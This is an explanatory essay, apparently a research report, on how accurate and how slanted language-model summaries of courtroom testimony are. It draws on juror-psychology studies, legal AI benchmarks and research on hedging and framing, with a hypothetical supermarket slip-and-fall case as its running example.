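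Simon and Holyoak call this coherence-based reasoning. The evidence shapes the conclusion, and the emerging conclusion changes how strong the evidence seems. This makes the five-link sum less reassuring, because the 90% figures may be too high. A judge who already believes that Dan ignored a warning may become surer that the assistant gave him one.

*How Well Do Jurors Reason?* (1994) describes a range of approaches among people reasoning as jurors, from building a single story and ignoring whatever didn't fit to building several accounts and testing each against the evidence and the other accounts. People who built a single story tended to choose more extreme verdicts and feel very certain. *The Jury Expert* (2009) reports that when the prosecution and the defence each offer a plausible story, jurors tend to believe both stories less. A judge who gets one neutral-sounding narrative from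 a model has no rival story to compare it with. Two competing narratives might be safer, even though each would be more one-sided.

### From mock jurors to juries and judges

None of these experiments tested a narrative written by a language model, so the claim that such narratives change verdicts is an extrapolation. The effect could be larger than in the experiments, because the mock jurors received all the evidence and a judge who is given a summary may not. It could also be smaller, because a judge can check the transcript and ask the lawyers what is missing. Lawyers already tell competing stories in most trials, so it is more useful to compare a model's narrative with theirs than with evidence in no particular order.

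The research also covers few cases. The interviews, the memory test and the order experiment all used the same stabbing case. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington said that they had not studied extremely violent or racially charged crimes, and that a few of their mock jurors had skipped parts of the process the theory describes.

The students in the order experiment decided alone, whereas real juries deliberate. Discussion might correct a misleading story, since Bornstein and Greene report in *Jury Decision Making* (2011) that jurors have good collective memories and tend to keep to the evidence. But they also report that in about 90% of trials the verdict is the one that most jurors favoured at the start. A majority can also magnify a shift in individual opinion. If 12 jurors each independently had a 31% chance of favouring guilt, about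 5% of juries would begin with a majority for conviction. At 78%, about 97% would. Real jurors differ from one another much more than this calculation assumes, so it shows only that deliberation needn't cancel out the effect of a story.

Research on actual group decisions is mixed. Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 studies, published between 1955 and 1999, of real or mock juries that deliberated. They found that many factors had consistent effects, including trial structure, the strength of the evidence and pretrial publicity. Bornstein and Greene conclude that the evidence itself has the greatest influence on jurors' verdicts. Qiao and Lagnado note that findings conflict on whether it helps to go first or last. There is little direct evidence from jury rooms, although *Stories from the Jury Room* (2009) uses transcripts of real deliberations to examine the stories jurors tell each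 other.

A good story is therefore more likely to matter when the evidence is evenly balanced, and it probably won't save a hopeless case. But Bornstein and Greene point out that close cases are the ones that tend to reach a jury, because the parties usually settle or drop the others.

Some psychologists think that people weigh and add up the evidence without needing a story. Hastie accepts that these models usefully describe the overall pattern of jurors' judgments, but he thinks they leave out how jurors reach them. In a chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993), he and Pennington allow that such a model is adequate when someone judges a few independent facts on a single known scale. They also expect people to skip the story when they recognise a familiar pattern. The default judgments in California's debt cases come close to both descriptions, since a reviewer mostly compares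 dates and amounts with a list. The way the evidence is told should matter less there than in a dispute over what one employee said to another.

There is very little evidence about professional judges. In a pilot study, Hastie and Pennington observed four trial judges responding to two of the cases used with mock jurors. Like the jurors, the judges built stories, but they knew the legal requirements in advance and looked for evidence on each one. They also spent much more time than the jurors on whether witnesses were believable and whether one fact followed from another. At the end of a routine case, they tended to compare it with earlier cases they remembered instead of checking the story against a list of legal requirements.

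Bornstein and Greene report that judges agree with juries' verdicts in about 75% to 80% of criminal cases and that judges are open to the same sorts of biases as jurors. We can't tell from this agreement how much the story mattered, because either a good story or good evidence could have persuaded both.

If the four judges were typical, training offers some protection against a persuasive narrative, but only when the judge has the details that would raise doubt. A judge who watches the shop assistant hesitate, or reads her words "or I was going to tell him," has reason to doubt her, but even an experienced judge who reads only "told manager" in a summary has none.

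## How accurate are model-written summaries of a record?

Model-written summaries can mislead a judge by leaving out a witness's doubts or adding things she never said, so the practical risk depends on how often they do either. Researchers measure these two failures separately because a summary can have one without the other. In tests of legal work from November 2026, the best models get most points right, and some rarely invent anything serious. But even the best models miss at least one point in most tasks, and no results from these tests show how well models summarise conflicting testimony.

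### Faithfulness and coverage

Faithfulness is the degree to which a source supports the statements in a summary. To put a number on it, a researcher splits the summary into single claims, because one sentence often contains several. "After her break, at about 2:15, she saw water by the tills and told the manager" contains five: she had been on a break, she saw water, she saw it at about 2:15, it was by the tills, and she told the manager. The researcher looks for each claim in the transcript and then calculates:

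faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the summary

Coverage is the share of the source's important facts that the summary includes. Here the researcher starts from the transcript, lists its key facts and looks for each one in the summary:

coverage = key facts included / key facts listed

Suppose a summary of the shop assistant's deposition makes ten claims, and the transcript supports all but the one that puts the water by the freezers. Its faithfulness is 9/10, or 0.9. If a lawyer has listed twelve key facts in the deposition that she wants the judge to know, and the summary includes six, its coverage is 6/12, or 0.5.

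Researchers often call these two measures precision and recall, and combine them in a score called F1, which falls closer to the lower of the two. In this example F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. A court would do better to look at the two numbers separately, because false claims are easier to catch than missing facts.

Faithfulness and coverage both depend on someone's judgment. The assistant was only "pretty sure" that she had told Dan. A lenient checker would accept "she told the manager" as supported, but a strict one would reject it for dropping her doubt, and faithfulness would fall to 0.8. Coverage depends on who wrote the list of key facts. In their simplest form, the measures also give every item the same weight, so an error about which fixture the water was near lowers the score as much as an error about the time.

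The same errors can also produce a much higher rate when counted per summary rather than per sentence. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, cites a medical study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of model-written text and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If a witness summary had 50 sentences, each with an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 52% of such summaries would contain at least one. The clinicians rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, so on the same assumption about 28% of summaries would contain a major one. Errors probably cluster in difficult passages, which would lower both per-summary figures.

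### How far to trust the checkers

Checking a long summary by hand is slow. Scoring all the answers for the *Vals Legal AI Report*, Vals AI's February 2025 comparison of legal AI products with lawyers, would have taken one person more than 400 hours. Most researchers therefore use software for at least part of the checking.

Researchers often check summaries with an entailment model, a small language model trained to predict whether one text follows from another. Given the source and a sentence from the summary, the model estimates the probability that the source implies the sentence. Williams, for example, counted a sentence as faithful if the probability was above 0.5.

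Question-and-answer tests compare answers instead of sentences. A model answers a question such as "When did she see the water?" once from a trusted account and once from the summary. If one answer is 2:35 and the other is 2:15, the mismatch reveals a problem. Other researchers ask a model a fixed set of questions about the summary itself. One of the questions in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) is whether the summary presents uncertain information as definite, which is the right question for checking whether a summary has dropped a "maybe".

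Most of the legal benchmarks use a general-purpose model to grade documents. The model receives a document and one criterion, often with a reference answer, and returns a pass or a fail. Human annotators, who mark errors by hand, usually provide the standard for judging the other methods.

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compared several automatic checkers with human judgments of 120 short, model-written hotel descriptions. About 20 annotators judged each description, and the study measured how closely each checker's scores tracked the share of annotators who saw an error. A correlation of 1 would mean that the checker ranked the texts exactly as people did, and 0 would mean no relation. The best checker, a recent entailment model, reached 0.67. Counting how many words the summary shared with its source reached 0.63, although that method can barely distinguish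 "she told Dan" from "she never told Dan".

They then asked models to mark the errors in a larger set of hotel texts. In the batch with longer sources, GPT-4o marked 258 errors, while two groups of people had marked 176 and 154, and it often gave nonsensical reasons. o3-mini marked far too few errors, but the ones it marked were accurate.

The human annotators were not reliable either. Only 24% of the paid annotators passed both attention checks, and when the company's own experts reviewed a sample of the passages marked as errors, they found no error in slightly over half. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that people who couldn't quickly find a fact in a longer source marked it as unsupported. A clerk checking a summary against 250 pages of testimony might well make the same mistake.

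A correlation of 0.67 is high enough for comparing models over hundreds of summaries, but much too low for a judge to rely on when checking a particular sentence. Hotel blurbs also differ greatly from testimony, and the graders are now old. Newer graders are probably better, but *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026), a benchmark for summaries of court files, found that they still disagree with people quite often. Five models, including GPT-5, compared single details from two summaries and judged whether they matched, differed, or one contained the other. The models agreed with human judgments between 57% and 74% of the time. They did better at matching lists of details, with F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85.

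The choice of checker can also make a result unreliable. In the hotel study, an older entailment model's scores had only a 0.08 correlation with human judgment. Williams used a smaller model from the same family to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. That model may work better on medical text, but the sample he marked by hand is safer evidence.

### A prototype for depositions

Few researchers have tested summaries of depositions. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, present a prototype that turns these measures into a tool for the lawyer who has to check one. It works in four steps:

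1. A model extracts the key facts from the transcript and gives each one a citation, with the page and line where the support starts and ends.
2. A model compares the summary with this list and scores each fact 2 if it is fully present, 1 if it is partly present and 0 if it is missing.
3. The model tests each citation in the summary for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency.
4. The screen shows the problems beside the transcript, and the lawyer decides what to change.

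The tool can also show two summaries of the same deposition side by side, using colour to distinguish the facts they share from those in only one. A lawyer who asked for a short and a full version could see at once which facts the short one left out.

Farzi and colleagues illustrate the citation tests with a summary in which a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony supported the amount but did not mention life insurance. The prototype rated the citation as accurate and covered, but insufficient. Someone who checked only that "$10 million" appeared in the cited lines would have approved the sentence.

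The supermarket citation has a similar weakness. "Told manager (112:4–11)" points to the right lines, which do concern telling the manager. But a check is unlikely to catch "or I was going to tell him" unless it tests whether those lines are enough to support the statement.

The prototype is a demonstration. Farzi and colleagues don't report a study with lawyers or an error rate for any of the tests, so there is no evidence yet that it makes checking faster or more accurate. They set it up with nine public depositions from civil cases, averaging about 3,760 lines, or about 150 pages at the usual 25 lines a page. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries and Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, checked them. Lewis works for Nextpoint, a legal software company that supported the project.

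The design can also miss omissions. A model writes the list of key facts, so if it overlooks a fact, the check will not flag that fact as missing from the summary. The list also comes from only one transcript. Dan's trip to the bank is in his own deposition, so even a perfect check of the assistant's summary against her testimony would not find it. Farzi and colleagues want to let users add facts and mark some as vital, which would help a lawyer who already knows about the bank.

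### How lawyers did on the same tasks

The *Vals Legal AI Report* is the most useful source on how models compare with people. Law firms supplied real documents, questions and the points a good answer should contain. Vals AI gave the same tasks to AI products and to lawyers hired through an outside company. The lawyers had two weeks and thought the work came from an ordinary client.

| Task | Expected points | Lawyers | Best AI product |
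|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 20 documents | 197 | 50.3% | CoCounsel, 77.2% |
| 30 questions about six transcripts | 54 | 53.7% | Harvey Assistant, 77.8% |
| Ten chronologies | 118 | 80.2% | Harvey Assistant, 80.2% |

The lawyers left out about half of what the law firms expected in a summary, and all four products did better. This result complicates the argument for rejecting model summaries because they omit things. The products took between half a minute and six minutes per answer on average, while the lawyers took almost 39 minutes.

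But the test rewarded coverage much more than faithfulness. A model compared each answer with the expected points, so an extra false statement might not lower the score. Longer answers tended to score higher, and the lawyers wrote briefly, perhaps because nobody had told them who would read the summaries or why. Companies could also withdraw a product from a task before publication, as LexisNexis did for summaries and vLex did for chronologies. At least one participating company was a Vals AI customer. These problems make the exact size of the gap doubtful, but they are unlikely to fully explain a lead of 24 points or more.

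The transcript questions come closest to courtroom evidence. Some transcripts ran to more than 900 scanned pages. One question was how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, at her deposition. Page 2 lists three. On page 14, two lawyers from another firm say they also represent her, in her role as chief executive, so the answer is five. Only one product, Vincent AI, got it right, and the hired lawyers answered three. The lawyers and the other product had stopped at an answer that looked complete, just as a reader might stop at "quarter past two, maybe" and miss the later correction to 2:35.

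Lawyers did best on chronologies, where they tied with a model at 80.2%. The test included only ten chronologies, too few to show which is better. Vals AI suggests that the hard part is judging which events are relevant, and that practising lawyers may find this easier. If so, a model's timeline needs at least as much checking as its summary, even though courts tend to treat timelines as the safer use.

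### Summaries of whole court files

A judge usually has a whole file, not just a single transcript. Dou and colleagues gave 12 models from 2025 the documents from 100 American civil rights cases, with files of roughly 25,000 to 400,000 words. They compared the models' summaries with public summaries that legal experts had already written, spending one to four hours on each. The comparison covered 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought.

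The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6% (the share of details in its summaries that matched the experts' summaries) and a recall of 55.3% (the share of the experts' details that it included). Ten of the 12 models had precision at least ten points above their recall, which suggests that they omitted details more often than they made them up.

The study counted true details against Gemini if the expert had left them out, so fewer than a third of its details may have been false. The experts' summaries set the standard, so the study has no human score to compare with Gemini's. A second expert would also have scored below 100%, but nobody knows by how much.

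Models did well on facts that have one answer and appear in a predictable place. Gemini scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date. It scored 0.12 or less on the three items about settlements, although few of the cases had reached a settlement. The leading models scored around 0.4 to 0.5 on items about the factual basis of a case. Overall scores for the three models that could read a million tokens (word fragments) at once fell by 4 to 11 points from the shortest files to the longest. Experts wrote about 1,200 words on the longest cases, while most of the leading models wrote only 500 to 800.

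Reading the file in pieces and updating a running list of facts recovered much of what was missing and raised recall by an average of 28 points over the top five models' summaries. The comparison somewhat favours the list, because a list can be as long as needed. The method also made a different kind of mistake, where a wrong entry from one piece stayed on the list as the model read the rest. If the model wrote "manager told at 2:15" early on, it might keep that entry after reading that the manager was at the bank then.

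Summaries of shorter documents may contain a different mix of errors. Williams asked three models to summarise clinical trials from brief records, using only the information provided. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six qualities, from 1 for a clear failure to 3 for full faithfulness. The summaries scored lowest on avoiding unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, and second lowest on factual accuracy, with 2.29. A short source contains less to leave out, and a model that has to fill 150 words may add explanations that aren't in the record. The same might happen with a one-page witness statement, although one person's scores are weak evidence for that.

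### Results from late 2026

The models in these studies are at least several months old, and most date from 2025 or earlier. For current models, the best public evidence comes from the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of tasks written by Harvey, the company behind Harvey Assistant. A model receives a folder of documents and must produce a finished piece of legal work, which graders mark against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task, writing a memo on the risks of a business deal, that is graded on 57 criteria.

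Harvey counts a task as complete only if the model passes every criterion. It reasons that a memo that catches eight of ten serious risks is not 80% useful, because a missed one could wreck the deal. The same reasoning applies to a summary of the supermarket evidence that omits only the correction to 2:35. But the rule is harsh, because some missed criteria won't matter much. It also suits a summary that replaces the record better than one that helps a judge find the right page.

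Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for 44 models on Harvey's 120 private tasks, as of 19 November. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 96.3% of the criteria but only 27.1% of the tasks. The gap arises mostly because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task. On a task with 57 criteria, a model that passes each one 96.3% of the time will fail about two on average. If the failures were independent, it would pass the task about 12% of the time. Gemini passed 96.2% of the criteria in litigation tasks and 96.1% in arbitration tasks, close to its overall rate.

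Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check for hallucinations. Three models grade each piece of work, and a task scores nothing if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Five of the models on its board, all at their highest effort setting, show how far the two kinds of accuracy can come apart:

| Model (release, 2026) | Criteria passed | Tasks passed in full | Material hallucinations per task |
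|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (November) | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (October) | 95.5% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (September) | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

Of these five tools, Muse Spark passed the largest share of criteria but also had by far the most material hallucinations, more than 1.5 per task. Astra for Law had about one for every 33 tasks. A court that chose a tool only by how many expected points it included would pick Muse Spark, and its judges would then have to find the false statements themselves.

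The hallucination check may also change which model ranks higher. On Vals AI's board, which doesn't penalize hallucinations, Muse Wonder Full completed 23.3% of tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 16.3%. On the board that does, GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead. Vals AI warns against comparing the two boards directly because they use different software and graders, so the penalty may not fully explain the change in ranking.

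These results are good evidence that language models can avoid serious inventions when they work from documents, but weaker evidence about whether a model should draft a factual narrative. Many of the tasks don't involve disputed facts; one public example is a report on which contracts a company's buyer would need permission to take over. Artificial Analysis has only five tasks in each area of law. Neither board lists a score for lawyers. They might also complete few tasks under an all-or-nothing rule, since they missed many expected points in 2025.

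### Leaderboards and an old 17% figure

General hallucination leaderboards test something closer to plain summarising. Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector, relaunched its leaderboard around November 2025 with more than 7,700 articles, some of them about law. Each model had to summarise an article in no more than a fifth of its length, using only information from the article. Vectara's detector scored each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counted any summary scoring below 0.5 as a hallucination.

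Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries. More capable models did worse. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%, and the then-new Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. A court shouldn't assume that the model with the best general reputation writes the most faithful summaries. Hallucination rates were higher for longer and more complex articles, and the longest articles were only about 25,000 words, roughly 100 pages of transcript.

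These percentages depend on a detector that itself makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which presents Vectara's work, acknowledges that both trained detectors and model graders still struggle to identify hallucinations. Its alternative, FaithJudge, gives a model grader annotated summaries as examples. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model. The leaderboards compare models only with each other, so they can't show whether a paralegal would do better.

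Another figure often cited in debates about AI in court, 17%, comes from legal research, which is a different task. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading legal research tools and found hallucinations in more than 17% of answers (*AI on Trial*, Stanford HAI; journal version, *Hallucination-Free*, 2025). The tools had to find the relevant law and then answer a legal question, so they could go wrong by finding the wrong case or misunderstanding it. A model that summarises a deposition already has its source. It can still misreport the testimony, but the 17% figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

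Research tools have also improved. Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that three legal products and ChatGPT were all more accurate than a group of lawyers at legal research. But *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions hallucinations in filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026. Such cases show that professionals still miss mistakes, but not how often, because nobody counts the filings that had none.

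### Contested evidence

All these measures assume that the source supports one answer, but a trial record often supports two. The shop assistant's transcript supports the claim "she saw the water at 2:15", but her correction sheet contradicts it. A checker that finds only one of these documents will pass or fail the claim depending on which one it finds. An accurate summary would say that she first said about 2:15 and later changed it to 2:35, but a benchmark can reward that only if someone has written a criterion for it.

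None of the benchmarks described here reports a separate score for conflicting testimony. The 26 items that Dou and colleagues used cover filings, rulings, settlements and the background of a case, but none covers witnesses who disagree. For Vals AI's transcript questions, the law firms agreed on the expected answers in advance. Some of Harvey's litigation tasks may well include conflicts between documents, but the public scores don't separate them from everything else. Farzi and colleagues name conflicting testimony as one reason depositions are hard to review, but their prototype checks a summary against one witness at a time.

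Coverage is also a problematic measure in a contested case, because the two sides would list different key facts. Even if they agreed on a joint list of twelve, a summary that included six would score 0.5 whether it took three from each side or all six from one.

Researchers could measure most of this with existing methods. They could ask lawyers for both sides of a finished case to mark every conflict, correction and expression of doubt in the full record that might affect the result. Current models and experienced clerks would then write summaries of equal length without seeing the marks. A summary that gave both versions of 14 out of 20 marked conflicts would score 0.7 on conflicts, and researchers could score corrections and doubts the same way. The study would mainly require lawyers' time, but Dou and colleagues needed only 160 hours of human work to test their graders, less than the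 200 hours a person would take to summarise the transcript of Rodriguez's voting-rights trial.

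## What a summary can distort when every sentence is true

A draft can pass a vendor's sentence-by-sentence check and still lead a judge to the wrong finding, because its writer also chooses which facts to include, how firmly to state them and where to start. Researchers call these choices framing when they make the same facts suggest one reading over another.

### One cleaner, two opposite summaries

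Suppose the supermarket's cleaner also gives a deposition. Both sides agree that the customer fell at 2:40. The brackets summarize the lawyer's questions.

1. [What he did after lunch] The freezers first, then the tills.
2. There was water by the tills. I think I mopped it.
3. [When] Before half past two, I'd say. I don't wear a watch.
4. [Whether the floor was dry] Dry enough. You know what that floor's like.
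5. I put the yellow sign out. I always put the sign out.
6. Then I took the bucket out the back.
7. [For how long] Ten minutes? I got talking to a driver.
8. [What he found on his return] A lady on the floor, with people round her.
9. [Whether the floor was wet] Wet where she was, yeah.
10. [Where the sign was] Against the wall, by the trolleys.
11. [Who moved it] No idea. I didn't see anybody move it.
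12. [On seeing the cleaning log] That's my writing.
13. It says, "14:45, tills mopped, sign out."
14. So that's after she fell. I don't remember writing it.
15. [Whether he mopped once or twice] Once, I think. Could've been twice.

The cleaner contradicts himself, because he remembers mopping before 2:30 but wrote 2:45 in the log. There is also a gap in his evidence, since he can't say what happened to the floor while he was away. A summary that helps the shop might read:

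> The cleaner thinks he mopped the water by the tills, and puts this before half past two (2–3). He put out the yellow warning sign, as he always does (5). He was then away for about ten minutes (6–7). When he came back, a customer was on the floor, which was wet where she lay (8–9).

A summary that helps the customer might read:

> The cleaner found the customer on a wet floor, with the warning sign against the wall (8–10). His handwritten log entry puts the mopping and the sign at 14:45 (12–13), which he accepts was after she fell (14). He thinks he mopped once (15). He had been out the back, talking to a driver (6–7).

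A judge who read only the shop's version would probably conclude that the staff had dealt with the spill and that new water appeared soon afterwards. The customer's version suggests that the staff did nothing about the water until she slipped on it. The lines in brackets support every sentence in both, and both even keep an "I think". They differ in these choices:

| Choice | Helps the shop | Helps the customer |
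|---|---|---|
| When he mopped | His memory, without the remark about the watch | His log entry, without his failure to remember writing it |
| How often he mopped | Nothing | "Once", without "could've been twice" |
| The sign | He put it out | It was against the wall |
| His absence | Ten minutes in which new water could appear | A chat with a driver |
| The wet floor | At the end, so the water seems new | At the start, so the water seems old |
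| The opening | The cleaner at work | The customer on the floor |

A third version could state the problem openly:

> The cleaner remembers mopping the water before half past two, but he doesn't wear a watch (2–3). His log entry puts the mopping at 14:45, after the fall, and he doesn't remember writing it (12–14). He thinks he mopped once, but it could have been twice (15). He remembers putting the sign out (5) and later saw it against the wall, but doesn't know who moved it (10–11). He was away for perhaps ten minutes before he found the customer on a wet floor (6–9). His evidence doesn't establish whether that water was there when he left.

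This version still involves choices. For example, it omits "dry enough", and that omission helps the shop. But the judge can see from it what there is to decide. It is also nearly twice as long as either of the others, so a judge who asks for fifty words per witness may be forcing the model to produce a summary that favors one side.

### Distortions that pass the check

The shop's and the customer's versions differ mainly in what each leaves out. Doctors also seem to notice omissions in AI summaries more than inventions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of the feedback was positive, but the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than hallucinations. They could report only the omissions they noticed, so the real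 gap may be wider.

Writers can also lose hedges, the words that show how sure a speaker is. A slightly tighter edit of the shop's version would read "He mopped the water before half past two," and a lenient checker would pass it. The cleaner's remark about not wearing a watch is also a hedge, and a writer can drop it without making any remaining sentence false.

Merged accounts are harder to spot. "Staff noticed the water at about 2:15 and mopped it before half past two" combines the shop assistant's first answer with the cleaner's memory. By attributing both to "staff", the sentence presents two accounts that may conflict as a single, certain one. The assistant never mentioned any mopping, and she later changed her time to 2:35, by which point the cleaner says he had finished. They may have seen different spills, or one of them may be wrong.

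A summary can make a witness's silence on a point look like a denial. Nobody asked the cleaner in this extract whether he told a manager about the water, so "The cleaner did not mention telling a manager" is true, but a judge could easily read it as an admission that he didn't tell one. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* describes a similar problem. A clinician had asked a patient about hearing voices, and the AI note-taker wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician liked the rewording, but the researchers warn that such a note may imply a question that the clinician asked differently or not at all.

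The order of sentences can suggest cause. "The cleaner stopped to talk to a driver. The customer fell." Both sentences are true, but together they suggest that she fell because he was chatting. Starting from one person's point of view can also change who seems to be at fault. Everything the cleaner did looks late if the account opens with the customer on the floor, but the fall looks like bad luck if it opens with him mopping.

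Invented coherence, the borderline case, is a link of cause, time or motive that appears in the summary but not in the evidence. Suppose a summary says, "The cleaner mopped the spill, but the floor became wet again while he was away." The transcript gives some support for the mopping, the absence and the wet floor, but none for "again", so a good checker should reject the sentence. If the writer drops "again" and states the same facts in three separate sentences, most readers will draw the same conclusion, but the checker will have no unsupported sentence to reject. A vendor who trains a model to pass such checks could end up with drafts that imply more of their claims instead of stating them, which would be harder for a judge to review.

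### How often models drop a "maybe"

Lost hedges are the easiest of these distortions to measure, and the evidence covers fairly recent models. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model then compared each source and its rewrite, unlabeled, and judged whether one sounded more certain. Depending on the model and the task, certainty changed in 12.5% to 75.3% of rewrites. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

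The highest rates came from asking for a scientific finding in the style of The New York Times, which no court would do. Radiology is closer to testimony, because each sentence reports something about one patient whom the model knows nothing else about. Belem and colleagues also tested larger models on plain paraphrases of these sentences:

| Model | Certainty changed | Certainty raised |
|---|---|---|
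| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 17.4% |

Newer models may do better, but larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones from the same company. The percentages are also rough. When 129 people compared some of the same pairs of texts, they agreed with each other only weakly, but the judging model matched their average view at least as well as a typical person did.

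The results for longer texts are more encouraging. When models rewrote the full findings of a radiology report, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences, although nobody has checked that measurement against human judgments as thoroughly. At that rate, a 50-sentence witness summary would contain one to three sentences in which the witness sounded either more certain or less certain than she was. Such a change may be tolerable in a sentence about her break, but not in one about whether she told Dan.

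Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. After paraphrasing the radiology sentences once, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them. After paraphrasing its own output five times, it had raised the certainty of 40%. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. The radiology result is a reason to worry about methods that summarise summaries, and about a clerk's memo based on a model's digest of a paralegal's notes.

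Summaries may be especially likely to drop spoken doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with shortened versions and counted two kinds of hedges. Shortening tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty became relatively more prominent. Witnesses mostly use conversational hedges, such as "I'd say" and "quarter past two, maybe". A summary might therefore be more likely to keep an expert's "consistent with" than a shop assistant's "maybe", which would make the expert seem more careful.

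### Changes of tone, scope and emphasis

Omission is harder to measure than certainty, because someone has to decide what a fair summary would have included. Some researchers instead compare the tone of the source and the summary. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) report that models' summaries changed the source's sentiment in 26.42% of cases.

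*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with fewer models, covers 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. A model classified each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. Most changes in label between source and summary were to or from neutral, and complete reversals were rare. In one example, a customer complained about a tablet's storage and battery but wrote that he still enjoyed it most of the time and that it could be "super fast". The review supports everything in GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary, which kept the complaints and some of the praise. But the summary left out both of those remarks, and the label changed from neutral to negative.

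These models were small or old even in 2025, so we can infer little from the percentages about the models a court would buy today. Tone is also a poor guide to slant in evidence, since both summaries of the cleaner's deposition would probably count as neutral.

Models can also make a claim broader than its source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries had turned results about particular patients into statements about patients in general, past tense into present, or findings into advice. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models did not differ reliably from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee tested only whether the wording had become broader,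 so some of the broader statements may have been justified. In the supermarket case, a model would make a similar change if it turned "I put the yellow sign out" into "staff put out warning signs", which makes one man's memory of one afternoon sound like company practice.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for slanted emphasis without having to define a fair summary. He took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. Models then summarised both versions, and since the facts were otherwise identical, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

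Summaries by Google's Gemma were more direct about men's health problems and more often played down women's needs. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a pair of summaries in which the man's kept objective language about cognitive decline and fracture risk, while the woman's recast the same facts as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any of Rickman's measures. Both were small models released in 2024, so a court can't use this result to choose a model now. But it suggests that slant can vary a great deal between models of similar age and size, and that general claims such as "AI is biased" or "AI is neutral" are not much use to a buyer.

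Courts could adapt Rickman's method with little effort by swapping the names, sexes or ethnic backgrounds of the parties in a closed case, asking a model to summarize each version and comparing the summaries. Swapping the roles of company and customer would be harder, because the facts usually change with the roles.

### Where a fact sits in the file

A model may also give a fact less weight because of where it appears in the file. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a well-known 2023 experiment in which Liu and colleagues moved the relevant information to different places in a long input. Models answered less accurately when it was in the middle than when it was at the beginning or end. The 2025 paper also mentions work in which summaries of tweet collections could favour whichever dialect group's tweets came first.

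*Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the weakness to the kinds of retrieval that models learn during training, not to a loss of the information. If that is right, a model whose general summary skipped Dan's whereabouts in the middle of a file may still report them when a judge asks directly, but the judge would have to know to ask.

Summaries show a milder version of this effect. Alessa and colleagues divided each source into thirds and measured which third the summary most resembled. In their final results, summaries favoured the earlier material in 10.12% of cases. *When Bigger Isn't Better*, a 2026 study of political news, found that changing whether left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning articles came first made very little difference to the summaries. But it measured this by counting words and phrases shared with a reference summary, which might not distinguish the two versions of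 the cleaner's evidence, since they also share many words. A judge can test for the problem by running the same request with the documents in a different order, and should look harder at any fact that appears in only one of the results.

### Whether readers decide differently

Most of this research stops at the text. Alessa and colleagues went further and asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets and radios. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read a model's summary of a review said they would buy in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original review. (The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.)

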